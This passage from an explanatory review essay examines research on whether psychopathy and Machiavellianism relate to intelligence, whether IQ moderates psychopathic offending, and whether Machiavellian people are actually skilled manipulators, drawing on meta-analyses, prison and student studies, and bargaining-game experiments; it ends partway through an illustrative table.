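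Paulhus and Williams's study of 245 students fails this test. Its correlation of .05 between psychopathy and IQ has a 90 percent interval from about −.06 to .16, so the study neither found a relationship nor ruled out one large enough to matter. The meta-analytic averages do better. The intervals below are calculated from the ones Michels reports.

| Trait | Average correlation | 90% interval | Within ±.10 | Within ±.05 |
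|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | −.075 | −.096 to −.054 | Yes | No |
| Machiavellianism | .024 | −.014 to .062 | Yes | No |
| Narcissism | .025 | −.007 to .057 | Yes | No |

All three averages are therefore equivalent to zero if differences below 1.5 IQ points per standard deviation (a correlation of .10) don't matter, but none of them is equivalent to zero if the limit is half that. The psychopathy average differs significantly from zero and also passes the equivalence test at .10, so a correlation can be real and still be too small to matter by that limit.

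The result for psychopathy, however, does not hold after correction for reliabilities of .80 and .90, because the interval then runs from −.11 to −.06 and no longer fits within the limits. For Machiavellianism and narcissism, the result applies only to the studies Michels included. The test also concerns the average correlation, so it cannot show that the correlation is negligible in every setting.

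### People who are extreme on both traits

The evil genius of fiction is extremely high in both intelligence and dark traits, and a small correlation between the two affects the number of such people more than it affects averages. About 2.3 percent of people are at least two standard deviations above average on any bell-shaped trait, which for IQ means 130 or more. If two such traits are independent, the share of people above this level on both is 2.3 percent of 2.3 percent, or about 1 person in 1,900. The table shows how this share changes with the correlation, assuming that the two traits follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of a bell curve.

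| Correlation | People at least two standard deviations up on both traits | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| .30 | 1 in 490 | 2,040 |
| 0 | 1 in 1,900 | 520 |
| −.08 | 1 in 3,100 | 320 |
| −.32 | 1 in 23,000 | 43 |

A correlation of −.08 barely changes the average IQ of psychopathic people, but it reduces the number of people who are both highly intelligent and highly psychopathic by almost 40 percent. A city of a million people would still have about 320 of them. At −.32 it would have only 43, so the number depends heavily on which of Michels's two estimates is used.

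These numbers depend on the bell curve assumption, which nobody has tested for this group. A random sample of the population as large as Michels's (34,253 people) would include only about 11 people this high on both traits. Doubling that number would raise the overall correlation by only about .002. The meta-analyses therefore provide almost no direct evidence about very intelligent psychopaths, who could be considerably more or less common than the table suggests without anyone having noticed.

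### Correlation, independence and cause

Two traits are independent if knowing a person's level of one gives no information about the other. If psychopathy and IQ were independent, people at every level of psychopathy would have the same average IQ, the same spread of IQs and the same share of very high scorers. A correlation of zero means only that the best-fitting straight line is flat. Suppose psychopathic people had the same average IQ as everyone else, 100, but a standard deviation of 20 instead of 15. The correlation would be zero, but 6.7 percent of psychopathic people would have an IQ above 130, almost three times the usual share. This cannot happen if the two traits follow a bivariate normal distribution, because uncorrelated traits are then always independent.

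A correlation near zero would not show that neither trait affects the other, because two effects can cancel out. Intelligence might encourage manipulation by making it more successful, and discourage it by giving people honest ways to get what they want. If the first effect alone would produce a correlation of .15 and the second one of −.15, the overall correlation would be zero. The "evil genius" and "compensatory" hypotheses could then each describe a real influence. The average correlations are evidence against either influence being much stronger than the other, but not against both existing.

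A correlation can also exist without either trait influencing the other. A deprived childhood, for example, might make people more antisocial and lower their test scores. The average correlation of −.08 could come entirely from shared causes like this.

Intelligence could also affect what psychopathic people do without affecting how many of them there are. An intelligent psychopath might commit fraud where a less intelligent one commits robbery, or might avoid crime altogether. These differences in behavior would not change the correlation between psychopathy and intelligence. Michels lists this possibility as an open question.

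## Whether intelligence changes how psychopathic traits show themselves

Since 1979, psychologists have tested whether intelligence changes what psychopathic people do, and their results conflict. In some samples, more intelligent psychopathic people committed less crime than less intelligent ones, and in others they committed more. The effects are mostly small, and many studies can't distinguish people who offend less from people who get caught less.

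### Correlation and interaction

Two traits interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. They can interact even if they are uncorrelated. In the invented population below, 10 percent of men at each level of intelligence are psychopathic, so psychopathy and IQ are uncorrelated.

| | Lower IQ | Higher IQ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of men who are psychopathic | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
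| Psychopathic men convicted of violence | 30% | 12% | 18 points |
| Other men convicted of violence | 5% | 2% | 3 points |

Among psychopathic men, 18 fewer per 100 have been convicted among those with higher IQs than among those with lower IQs. Among other men, the difference is only 3 per 100. Intelligence is a moderator here because it changes how strongly psychopathy is related to violence.

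Two separate effects can look like an interaction. Suppose a higher IQ went with 3 fewer convicted men per 100 among both psychopathic and other men, so that 27 percent of the more intelligent psychopathic men had a conviction, compared with 30 percent of the less intelligent ones. Less intelligent psychopathic men would still be the most violent group, because they have both risk factors. An interaction requires the gap in conviction rates between IQ levels to differ between psychopathic and other men.

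The answer also depends on whether researchers compare differences or proportions. In the table, a higher IQ goes with a 60 percent lower conviction rate in both groups, so comparing proportions would show no interaction. Studies of psychopathy have used both kinds of comparison, which may explain why some of their results conflict.

### The moderated-expression model and its rivals

Hall and Benning (2006) suggested that criminal and non-criminal psychopathic people may have the same condition, with the same causes and severity, and that some other characteristic changes how it shows. Psychologists call this the moderated-expression model. *Examination of Intelligence as a Compensatory Factor in Non-Criminal Psychopathy* (Wall, Sellbom and Goodwin, 2013) lists characteristics that might have this effect: intelligence, exceptional talent, education, social class, effective socialisation and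 temperament. Steinert, Lishner and colleagues later expanded on the model in *Conceptualizing successful psychopathy*.

The argument is that intelligence affects what a callous person does when they see a chance to gain at someone else's expense and have no moral objection to taking it. A more intelligent person is more likely to foresee the punishment and hold back. They also have more legal ways to exploit people, such as flattering and backstabbing their way to a promotion. If they do commit a crime, they can plan it better and are less likely to be arrested, which would reduce convictions without reducing crime.

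Social background could work in a similar way. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, discusses the explorer Richard Burton, who some scholars say had a "talent for psychopathy". One suggestion is that Burton might have become a criminal if his father had been a London butcher instead of an army colonel.

The differential-severity model holds that successful psychopaths are less psychopathic. Gao and Raine (2010) trace a version of it to Cleckley, who described businessmen, physicians and scientists with psychopathic traits but no arrests, and regarded them as "incomplete manifestations" of the disorder. The differential-configuration model holds that successful psychopaths have a different mix of traits, such as more boldness and less impulsivity. *Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness* tests the three original models and four hybrids of them.

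The models predict different patterns of psychopathy scores. If severity explains success, successful psychopaths should have lower scores overall. If the mix of traits explains it, they should score higher on some parts and lower on others. If moderated expression explains it, they should have the same profile as unsuccessful psychopaths and differ in something else, such as IQ. These predictions are hard to test with the PCL-R because it counts criminal behaviour towards the psychopathy score, so people who avoid crime automatically look less severe.

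PsyPost's *Is the successful psychopath a myth or reality* describes a study of 29 people with psychopathic traits, some of whom had convictions. The convicted group scored higher on some measures, such as charm and guiltlessness, and lower on others. This counts somewhat against the severity model, but 29 people are too few to show that the two groups are equally psychopathic overall.

Self-control may matter more than intelligence. Research reported by The Psychologist found that traits related to conscientiousness distinguished more successful psychopathic people from less successful ones, even when the researchers defined success as being enrolled in school. In 2025, *The Development and Validation of the Successful Psychopathy Scale* still described successful psychopathy as poorly understood.

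### Adult prisoners

*Psychopathy, Intelligence and Emotional Responding* reports that Heilbrun (1979) found that, among highly psychopathic people, those with lower IQs had committed more violent and impulsive offences than those with higher IQs. To find out why, Heilbrun (1982) studied 168 male prisoners in *Cognitive Models of Criminal Violence Based Upon Intelligence and Psychopathy Levels*. Less intelligent psychopaths had the highest risk of violence, which Heilbrun attributed to poor impulse control, low empathy and a lack of inhibitions about hurting people.

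In Heilbrun's study, more intelligent psychopaths had better impulse control and more empathy. Heilbrun proposed that empathy made them more aware of a victim's pain, and so made cruelty more rewarding. On this account, intelligence makes violence less frequent but more sadistic. The data suggested this explanation, but the study did not test it.

*Intelligence (IQ) and Crime* (Fegadel and Jennings, 2016) describes a larger study, by Walsh, Swogger and Kosson (2004), that did not find an interaction between psychopathy and IQ. The participants were 326 white and 348 black male inmates. Psychopathy correlated with violence at .20 in both groups. IQ correlated with violence at −.13 among the white inmates and not significantly among the black inmates. As in Heilbrun's studies, psychopathic inmates with low IQs were the most violent, but the two risk factors were additive.

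Other studies of adult offenders point in both directions:

- Beggs and Grace (2008), as Watts and colleagues report, found that more intelligent psychopathic offenders were less likely to commit another sexual offence.
- Megargee and Carbonell (1993) found that white offenders with low IQs and high psychopathy were the most prone to use or threaten violence for gain. Among black offenders, those with high IQs were the most prone to it, whatever their psychopathy.
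- Johansson and Kerr (2005) found that the most intelligent psychopathic prisoners had the most severe criminal histories, including violence. Among non-psychopathic prisoners, the most intelligent had the fewest problems.

*Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* cites research linking higher intelligence in psychopathic people to earlier aggression and to more problem behaviour inside and outside institutions. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence helps psychopathic people restrain themselves. In 2024, *Assessment of Psychopathy Among Justice-Involved Adult Males With Low Versus Average Intelligence* still described the evidence as mixed on whether psychopathy and low IQ together increase the risk of violence.

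### Young offenders

Several studies of adolescents found the reverse of Heilbrun's result. In *Verbal Ability and Delinquency*, Muñoz, Frick and colleagues (2008) gave 100 detained boys a vocabulary test and questionnaires about callousness and other traits, and asked them which offences on a list they had committed. They split the boys at the midpoint of each scale. Among less callous boys, those with better vocabularies reported less violence, but callous boys with better vocabularies reported the most violence of any group.

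The interaction between callousness and vocabulary accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in violence that their separate effects left unexplained. It did not appear for non-violent offences or age at first offence. Narcissism did not interact with vocabulary, although one might expect verbal skill to matter more for manipulation than for callousness.

The callous boys with better vocabularies also had the weakest skin conductance response, a sign of emotional arousal, when an apparent opponent taunted them during a computer game. Muñoz and colleagues suggested that the boys' emotional deficits, rather than their verbal ability, might explain the violence. Vocabulary may protect most boys because it goes with better self-regulation, but it may do little for boys who react weakly to other people.

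Palo Alto University's *IQ Moderates the Relation between Psychopathy and Juvenile Offending* summarises a study by Hampton, Drabick and Steinberg (2014). They followed 1,354 serious juvenile offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix. They rated psychopathy from interviews and files, and asked the young people about their offences. At the start, those with both higher psychopathy and higher IQs reported the most aggression and the most crime for money. The interaction between psychopathy and IQ held only for crime for money after three years, and only for aggression after seven.

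This study is the best evidence that intelligence can make psychopathic young people more harmful, because its sample is large and it used a standard IQ test. But the effect had gone after seven years, and it would probably have lasted if intelligence made psychopathic people better at profitable crime. *Does Executive Functioning Moderate the Association Between Psychopathic Traits and Antisocial Behavior* (2025) used data from the same project but tested mental control instead of IQ. It is a useful extension, but not a replication in new people.

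Intelligence may also affect the type of crime. Wall and colleagues cite research by Barker and colleagues (2010) on adolescents with severe conduct problems. Those with higher verbal IQs showed less impulsive physical aggression but committed more premeditated theft. A single total for antisocial behaviour could hide this pattern because the two effects would cancel out.

Allen, Gullapalli and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth*, used arrests instead of self-reports. They followed 254 boys for five years after release from a New Mexico correctional facility, and police rearrested 65 percent of them for a felony. Higher psychopathy scores and lower IQ each predicted rearrest. Among boys with equal psychopathy scores and similar histories of drug dependence, those with IQs 15 points higher had roughly a quarter less risk of rearrest at any given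 time.

IQ did not interact with total psychopathy, but it did interact significantly with some parts of it. A higher IQ protected boys less if they were impulsive, and more if they were charming and manipulative. Allen and colleagues conclude that low IQ worsens the risk from psychopathic traits, but their coefficients support this only for charm. No interaction was significant for violent felonies, or among the 193 Hispanic boys analysed separately.

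These findings provide little evidence about highly intelligent psychopaths. The boys in the vocabulary study averaged about 82 on a scale where 100 is average, so many in the "high verbal ability" group were below average for their age. The New Mexico boys had an average IQ of 92. If their scores followed a bell curve, only about three of them had an IQ above 120.

### Students

Students are more intelligent than prisoners on average, and researchers can ask them about crimes that the police never discovered. Wall and colleagues gave 372 American undergraduates, three quarters of them women, an intelligence test, a psychopathy questionnaire and a list of 16 crimes. Half the students reported none of the crimes. About a third reported driving while drunk or high, which was the most common crime.

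The table shows the interactions between psychopathy and intelligence. Each figure is the percentage difference in expected crimes for a student one standard deviation above average in both traits, compared with what the traits would predict separately. A negative figure means intelligence weakens the link between psychopathy and crime.

| Psychopathy measure | Total intelligence | Verbal | Non-verbal |
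|---|---|---|---|
| Total psychopathy | −8%* | −11%* | −3% |
| Fearless dominance (boldness) | −17%* | −12%* | −14%* |
| Self-centred impulsivity | +9% | +4% | +12%* |
| Coldheartedness | −1% | −3% | −2% |

\* Statistically significant before correction for multiple tests.

Each additional standard deviation of boldness went with about 80 percent more crimes among students one standard deviation below average in total intelligence, and about 24 percent more among students one standard deviation above average. This fairly large difference fits the moderated-expression model, but only for a trait whose place in psychopathy is disputed.

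Callousness did not interact with intelligence, so students reported about 25 percent more crime for each standard deviation increase in callousness, whatever their intelligence. Impulsive students with high non-verbal ability reported more crime than expected, which was the opposite of the prediction.

Wall and colleagues ran 24 tests for interactions between intelligence and psychopathic traits, including tests in a separate part of their model that estimated who would commit no crimes. Eight were significant, two of them in that separate part, but the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. Only two of the eight, both for boldness, would remain significant after a strict correction.

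Watts and colleagues repeated the test with 1,257 students. Most interactions were not significant, and those that were typically accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in behaviour. Bold students again had less trouble with the law if they were intelligent. However, on a different questionnaire, students with a history of antisocial behaviour had more trouble with the law if they were intelligent.

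Watts and colleagues did find one kind of interaction between intelligence and callousness. Coldhearted students were less likely to do considerate things, such as returning borrowed items promptly, but this link was weaker among more intelligent students. Perhaps intelligent people see that being considerate benefits them even if they don't care about others. The effect was tiny, though, and the researchers found no similar effect for crime.

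### Why small studies disagree

Interactions are much harder to detect than ordinary correlations. Most people are near the average on at least one of the two traits, so a study depends heavily on the few who are extreme on both. Measurement error also obscures interactions more, because an interaction term multiplies two imperfect scores. If a psychopathy scale with a reliability of .80 and an intelligence test with a reliability of .90 are uncorrelated, their product has a reliability of only .72.

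Wall and colleagues cite reviews in which the average interaction explains only 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the variation in an outcome. In an ordinary regression, a study would need about 2,600 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction that explains 0.3 percent, and about 7,800 for one that explains 0.1 percent. The studies above are all much smaller. Even at 0.3 percent, a sample of 1,257 would give about a 50 percent chance of detecting the interaction, and a sample of 372 less than a 20 percent chance.

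Non-significant results in these samples are therefore weak evidence against an interaction, and significant ones are probably exaggerated. With 100 people, an interaction has to explain about 3.9 percent of the remaining variation to be significant. The interaction between callousness and vocabulary among the detained boys was just above this threshold, so if it is real, it is probably much smaller than estimated.

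Intelligence probably has only a small overall effect on how much crime psychopathic people commit, since a large effect in either direction would show up more consistently. It could still matter more for particular traits or types of crime.

### Offending less or being caught less

Even a reliable interaction would be hard to interpret if the outcome were convictions. Suppose that 60 percent of psychopathic men and 10 percent of other men commit a violent crime, whatever their IQ. If courts convict half of the less intelligent offenders and a fifth of the more intelligent ones, the conviction rates will match those in the invented table at the start. Intelligence would appear to greatly reduce violence among psychopathic men, when it had only reduced offenders' chance of being convicted.

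Some evidence suggests that intelligence changes how psychopathic traits show themselves. Widom (1977) recruited people outside prison with advertisements for traits such as egocentrism and fearlessness. According to Wall and colleagues, these people had about as many arrests as psychopathic people in prison samples typically have, but fewer convictions. They were also more intelligent and of higher social class. Cunning may have helped them avoid conviction, but it had not prevented their arrests, and good lawyers could also explain the difference in convictions.

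Ishikawa and colleagues (2001) found that "successful" psychopaths had better executive functioning, the mental control used in planning and problem solving, than both unsuccessful psychopaths and ordinary people. The study's title describes both groups of psychopaths as criminal, so "successful" apparently meant that they had escaped conviction. Wall and colleagues, however, call the successful group non-criminal.

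Allen and colleagues acknowledge that intelligence might reduce rearrests either by discouraging crime or by helping people avoid detection. Muñoz and colleagues cite research by Moffitt and Henry (1991) showing that the link between poor verbal ability and delinquency does not exist solely because less intelligent offenders are caught more often. It is less clear whether this also holds for psychopathic people.

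Among the New Mexico boys, charm was associated with a smaller increase in the risk of rearrest if the boy was intelligent. Among the 269 young violent offenders in Sweden, charm was associated with more lifetime aggression if the man was intelligent. The Swedish researchers measured aggression from interviews as well as files, so they could count incidents that never led to an arrest. We would expect both results if intelligent, charming offenders did more harm and were caught less.

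Neither result is strong enough to establish that intelligence changes how psychopathic traits show themselves. In the Swedish study, charm, intelligence and their interaction together explained only 2.9 percent of the variation in aggression. Most of the men scored zero on charm, and a few unusual cases affected the result. The study found no interaction for callousness, impulsivity or criminal behaviour.

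Self-reports have their own problems, since psychopathic people may conceal crimes or boast about ones they never committed.

Collider bias could also distort results from samples of offenders. If intelligent offenders are harder to catch, the intelligent ones in custody will tend to have committed more crimes before their arrest, which could make intelligence appear to increase offending. This could partly explain the findings on juvenile offenders, but it doesn't easily explain why better vocabularies were associated with more violence among callous boys and less among other boys.

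Wall and colleagues suggest comparing psychopathic prisoners with similarly psychopathic people in the community who have no criminal record. This would avoid relying on prisoners alone, but without a good measure of undetected crime, researchers could still mistake offenders who were never caught for law-abiding people.

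## Whether Machiavellian people are skilled manipulators

Machiavellian people are clearly more willing than others to manipulate people, but there is little evidence that they are better at it. They often do well in short bargaining games against strangers, but part of their success comes from breaking promises and keeping money that other people would share, and neither takes much ability. On tests of the skills that manipulation ought to require, such as reading emotions, they mostly do no better than average, and often worse.

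### Willingness, confidence and skill

A person can be willing to manipulate others, believe they are good at it, or be good at it, and any of these can occur without the others. A doctor who is able to manipulate patients may never want to, and a habitual liar may wrongly believe that their lies go unnoticed.

Machiavellianism questionnaires mostly measure willingness to manipulate. The Mach-IV asks people whether they agree with statements such as "It is wise to flatter important people". Benedict (1972), in *Machiavellianism and Power-Dependence Relations in Same and Mixed-Sex Triads*, points out that agreement reflects what people think works and what they think is right, rather than the techniques they use. *The Development and Validation of a New Machiavellianism Scale* (2009) defines the trait as a propensity to distrust others, manipulate them amorally, and seek control and status.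 This definition doesn't require the manipulation to succeed either. The Short Dark Triad's item about liking to use "clever manipulation" mixes willingness with confidence, since people who think they manipulate clumsily may well disagree with it.

Richard Christie, who created the Mach-IV, began by asking what a successful manipulator would be like. He and two political scientists proposed four characteristics: little emotional involvement with other people, little concern for conventional morality, no serious mental disorder, and little commitment to any ideology. None of these is a special talent. On this theory, people of ordinary ability can succeed as manipulators because sympathy and principle do not hold them back.

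The trait is also distinct from "Machiavellian intelligence", a term from a hypothesis about primate evolution. Monkeys and apes have large brains for their body size, and in the 1980s the primatologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten, among others, argued that the main reason was the demands of living in complicated groups, where animals benefit from keeping track of alliances, cooperating with the right partners and occasionally deceiving a rival. If the hypothesis is right, it helps explain why humans in general are good at social reasoning. It does not predict that people who agree with cynical statements are better at it than people who disagree.

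### The ten-dollar game

Much of the case that Machiavellian people are skilled manipulators goes back to experiments that Christie and the psychologist Florence Geis published in 1970. In the simplest one, which Benedict describes, three people sat at a table with ten $1 bills on it. The money would go to any two of them who agreed on how to split it, evenly or unevenly, but they could not share it with the third. The game ended when two players had an agreement that the third could not get them to break.

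In this game, the player left out of an agreement can always break it by making a better offer. Suppose Ann and Ben agree to take $5 each. Carl, who would get nothing, can offer Ann $6 and keep $4. Ben can then offer Carl $5, and the bargaining can continue indefinitely. The result therefore depends on who can persuade a partner to stop bargaining and who is willing to drop a partner for a better deal.

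In all seven groups that Christie and Geis observed, the player with the highest Machiavellianism score was one of the two who shared the money. Any given player would be in the final pair two thirds of the time by chance, so the probability of seven out of seven is (2/3)⁷, or about 6 percent. With only seven games, even a perfect record just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The real advantage could also be modest. If high scorers made the final pair 80 percent of the time instead of 67 percent, they would have a perfect record in about one experiment in five.

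Machiavellianism correlated much more strongly with success, at .71, in a longer game called the Con Game, in which players formed and broke alliances over a series of rounds. A correlation that high is hard to believe. Christie and Geis put the reliability of a later version of the questionnaire, the Mach-V, in the .60s, and a scale with a reliability of .65 can be expected to correlate with anything at no more than about .81. A correlation of .71 would then imply that Machiavellianism almost entirely determines who wins, so luck or an unusual mix of players probably inflated it.

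Scores in the Con Game also reflected both skill and willingness to betray a partner. According to Christie and Geis, they depended on getting into alliances, obtaining a large share, and betraying a partner at a strategic moment. An equally skilled bargainer who refused to betray anyone would have scored lower.

### When high scorers win

Christie and Geis concluded that high scorers on Machiavellianism do best when people bargain face to face, have room to improvise, and can be distracted by feelings that have nothing to do with winning. In the Con Game, their advantage was largest when the bargaining was ambiguous. High scorers concentrate on the points, while low scorers worry about fairness or what the others think of them.

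Benedict's own experiment suggests that this advantage is fragile. Students played in 32 groups of three, and each group had one high scorer and two low scorers. Each group played two ten-round games. In each round, players held numbered tiles that gave them equal or unequal bargaining strength. Two players could combine their tiles to win points, which they split as agreed. Players won $5 for finishing first, $3 for second and $1 for third.

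In the 24 groups Benedict had planned, the experimenter explained the game aloud and encouraged everyone to bargain. High scorers did no better than low scorers. Benedict then added eight all-male groups that received only written instructions, and in these the high-scoring men won. The difference between these eight groups and the original all-male groups was significant, but only four of the original groups were all male.

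Benedict suggests that the explanation removed ambiguities that had bothered low scorers more than high scorers, and made low scorers more active and the groups friendlier. If so, high scorers are skilled at exploiting other people's confusion, but lose their advantage when everyone understands the rules.

Some of Benedict's observations show how hard it is to tell skill from a lack of embarrassment. In one group, two men agreed to toss a coin for first place. The high scorer lost, proposed the best of three, and as he kept losing, invented one reason after another to toss again. His opponent was late for a job but went on tossing until the high scorer won once and took the prize. Another winner, a low scorer, had made a series of deals with both opponents, agreeing to balance an unequal split in one round with the split in a later round. This strategy took at least as much planning, and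 it only works for someone the other players trust.

### Trust, common funds and poker

Wilson, Near and Miller (1996) reviewed the psychological research on Machiavellianism and the evolutionary research on social intelligence. Psychologists cite their review, among others, for the conclusion that high scorers manipulate more and succeed more often. Later experiments with money give a clearer idea of where the success comes from.

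In a trust game, one player can pass money to a stranger, which increases the total, and the stranger then decides whether to share the gain or keep it. People who score high on Machiavellianism seem to trust strangers about as much as other people do, but Gunnthorsdottir, McCabe and Smith (2002), in *Using the Machiavellianism instrument to predict trustworthiness in a bargaining game*, found that they were much more likely to betray the other player's trust when it was profitable. If the two will never meet again, betrayal is the most profitable choice, and it takes no special skill.

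Bereczkei and Czibor found that high scorers contributed less to a common fund and finished with more money. This too could happen without any skill. Suppose four players have $10 each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into the fund and divides it equally among them. Players get back only 50 cents for each dollar they contribute. A player who contributes nothing therefore ends up $5 richer than if they had contributed everything, whatever the others do. Higher profits would be evidence of skill if high scorers also kept the others contributing, for example by hiding their own selfishness.

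*Anti-Sociality Increases Strategic Game Play* combines high Machiavellianism with low empathy, trustworthiness and agreeableness into one antisocial profile, and reports that people who fit it play economic games more strategically. Playing strategically means adjusting to what the other player can do in return, which is closer to skill than just keeping the money. But because the profile mixes several traits, the result may not be due to Machiavellianism.

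Poker is a better setting for studying deception, because bluffing is both acceptable and useful. In *Machiavelli as a poker mate* (Palomaki, 2016), 490 people made decisions in realistic poker hands. High scorers on Machiavellianism did not bluff more often than low scorers, but they bet more when they did. They also reported being more upset when an opponent with a strong hand tricked them by pretending to have a weak one, which doesn't fit the image of Machiavellians as cold and calculating. Larger bluffs are not necessarily better, since a bigger bet is more likely to make an opponent fold but loses more if the opponent calls. The study did not measure whether the bluffs fooled anyone.

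### Reading other people's minds

A manipulator should benefit from knowing what other people believe, want and feel, an ability psychologists call mind-reading or theory of mind. *Measuring Mindreading* divides this ability into a cognitive part, which concerns thoughts, and an affective part, which concerns feelings. The paper also notes that people who are better at mind-reading tend to have better relationships and behave more helpfully. So there is no particular reason to expect this ability in people who exploit others, unless they need it more.

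*What is the emotional core of the multidimensional Machiavellian personality trait?* describes conflicting results on how well Machiavellian adults understand other people's mental states. Paal and Bereczkei (2007) found no correlation between Machiavellianism and comprehension of situations with several layers of mental states, such as what one person thinks another person wants. Lyons and colleagues found that people who scored high on Machiavellianism did worse on a similar task. Other researchers have described Machiavellians as excellent mind-readers.

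These tasks measure a manipulator's skills imperfectly. They depend partly on memory and verbal comprehension, and a person could follow a complicated story without noticing that a colleague is nervous. Machiavellian people might also read others well only when they have something to gain, so a test with no reward would underestimate their ability. Still, if they were much better at reading people in general, they should have scored at least somewhat higher on these tests.

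Mind-reading may instead affect what people do with their Machiavellian attitudes. *The Dark Side of Emotion Recognition* reports a study in Germany and China that used the Eyes Test, in which people choose the word that best describes the expression in a photograph of eyes. Among German women with average or high scores, those who were more Machiavellian used more emotionally manipulative tactics. The link was not significant among those with low scores. The interaction between Machiavellianism and test scores explained about 2 percent of the variation in tactics and was only marginally significant (p = .05). It was also one of several tests in different groups, so it may well be due to chance. If it is real, women who are bad at reading faces may want to manipulate people but not try very often.

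### Emotional intelligence

Emotional intelligence is the ability to perceive, understand and manage one's own and other people's emotions. Ability tests measure it with problems that have better and worse answers, such as identifying the emotion in a face, while self-report questionnaires ask people to rate their own emotional skills. Scores on the two correlate at only about .12 to .23, so these self-ratings are a poor guide to people's actual skills.

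*The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits* (Miao, Humphrey and colleagues, 2018) pooled 38 studies and corrected the averages for unreliable measurement.

| Trait | Both kinds of test | Ability tests | Self-report | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −.29 | −.31 | −.27 | 4,748 |
| Psychopathy | −.17 | −.21 | −.16 | 5,725 |
| Narcissism | .02 | −.10 | .05 | 5,297 |

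The correlation of −.31 between Machiavellianism and emotional intelligence is far stronger than any found between Machiavellianism and IQ. On an IQ-style scale, emotional intelligence would be almost 5 points lower, on average, for each standard deviation increase in Machiavellianism. Some people are still high in both. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 1 person in 100 would be at least one standard deviation above average on both, compared with about 1 in 40 if the traits were uncorrelated.

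The studies behind these averages also differed widely in their results. For Machiavellianism, chance and similar statistical artefacts explained only 31 percent of the variation. The correlation was −.37 when researchers used the Mach-IV and −.22 when they used the Dirty Dozen, a 12-item questionnaire covering the whole dark triad. The choice of measure mattered even more for psychopathy, where the correlation was −.43 with the Dirty Dozen, −.03 with the PCL-R and .05 with one version of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory. Miao and colleagues found signs of severe publication bias in the studies of narcissism, moderate bias for psychopathy and hardly any for Machiavellianism, so missing studies would probably not change the Machiavellianism average much.

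A newer study, *Comparative analysis of Dark Triad traits* (2025), found a weaker result for Machiavellianism. Denogent, Megías-Robles and colleagues gave 222 students at the University of Málaga, more than three quarters of them women, both a 141-item ability test and a self-report questionnaire. The questionnaire covered attention to one's feelings, clarity about them, and "repair", the ability to recover from a bad mood.

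| Trait | Ability test | Attention | Clarity | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −.08 | .02 | .11 | −.02 |
| Narcissism | −.20* | .17* | .24* | .31* |
| Psychopathy | −.20* | .00 | .04 | −.10 |

\* Statistically significant.

Machiavellian students did not score clearly better or worse than others on the ability test. In this sample of 222, the 95 percent interval for the correlation of −.08 runs from about −.21 to .05. With tests as reliable as these, Miao and colleagues' −.31 would shrink to roughly −.25, which is outside that interval. The Málaga result therefore suggests a smaller deficit than the meta-analysis does, at least among Spanish students, and any advantage would probably be small.

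Narcissistic students had the largest gap between confidence and skill. They rated themselves higher on all three self-report scales but did worse on the ability test, so the questionnaire alone would have made them look emotionally intelligent. Psychopathic students also did worse on the test, but did not rate themselves lower.

One objection to all these results is that ability tests may partly measure kindness. Miao and colleagues treat empathy as a central part of emotional intelligence. If a question asks how best to help an upset friend, a Machiavellian may answer poorly because they have never cared to find out, or because they would handle the friend differently. Tests of managing emotions are more open to this objection than tests of recognising them. But in Málaga, Machiavellianism had similarly small correlations with perceiving emotions (−.11) and managing them (−.09), neither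 significant. Even if the objection explains the whole deficit, it shows at most that Machiavellians have ordinary emotional skills.

Some researchers believe in a "dark" emotional intelligence, which people use to exploit others. The idea is reasonable, because knowing what makes people feel ashamed or flattered is useful for both helping and hurting them. Côté and colleagues (2011) found that knowing how to regulate emotions can assist both considerate and harmful behaviour. An emotionally skilled Machiavellian may therefore do more damage than an unskilled one, but this does not show that Machiavellians are usually skilled.

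### Lying

Kashy and DePaulo, who studied lying in everyday life, describe high scorers on Machiavellianism as people who openly admit that they will lie, cheat and manipulate to get what they want. This is evidence of their willingness to lie, not their skill at it. Even a complete record of someone's lies would not show how many had worked, because people often notice a lie and say nothing.

Research on children links successful deception to mind-reading, but the direction of the link depends on the task. Children who are better at deceiving tend to do better on false-belief tasks, which test whether they understand that another person can believe something untrue. They tended to do worse on tests of recognising a faux pas, a remark that hurts someone by accident. A child may therefore be able to plant a false belief in someone without being sensitive to that person's feelings. These findings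 concern deception in children generally, not a Machiavellian personality.

Intelligence probably helps people lie. In the studies of faking described earlier, more intelligent people gave answers closer to an ideal profile, which is a measure of how well people deceive rather than how often. But Machiavellian people are no more intelligent than others on average, so they can expect almost no benefit from this. Even if intelligence correlated at .50 with skill at lying, Machiavellianism's correlation of .024 with IQ would by itself give it a correlation of only about .01 with that skill. Faking a questionnaire is also easier in some ways than lying to someone's face, since nobody hears the liar's voice or asks a follow-up question.

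### The case for skill

In a book on Machiavellianism, Tamás Bereczkei credits Machiavellians with a complex set of abilities and a rational, sober mind undisturbed by emotion. Supporters of this view can point to Machiavellians' flexible tactics, cold calculation and short-term gains.

Flexibility is the most convincing of these. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Christie and Geis found that high scorers became more cooperative when they played for real money. Kashy and DePaulo add that high scorers avoid exploiting people who might retaliate, and call them "scheming but not stupid". Choosing when to cheat takes judgement, which impulsive psychopaths often lack. But high scorers could also have responded to the money because they care more about it, and avoiding people who might retaliate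 takes only basic caution.

The evidence for cold calculation is weaker. High scorers may be less distracted by concern for others, which would help in a bargaining game, but that doesn't mean they control their own emotions. The poker players were more upset than others when an opponent tricked them.

High scorers do make gains in games, but most of the games are short and involve strangers. In ordinary life, people remember who cheated them and warn their friends. A tactic that wins $6 may later lose the player a useful ally, so success in a single game is weak evidence of skill at manipulating people over time.

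Someone who manipulates people often can also seem skilled simply because some attempts succeed. Consider two invented people over a month:

| | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scorer | 20 | 30% | 6 | 14 |
| Low scorer | 5 | 60% | 3 | 2 |

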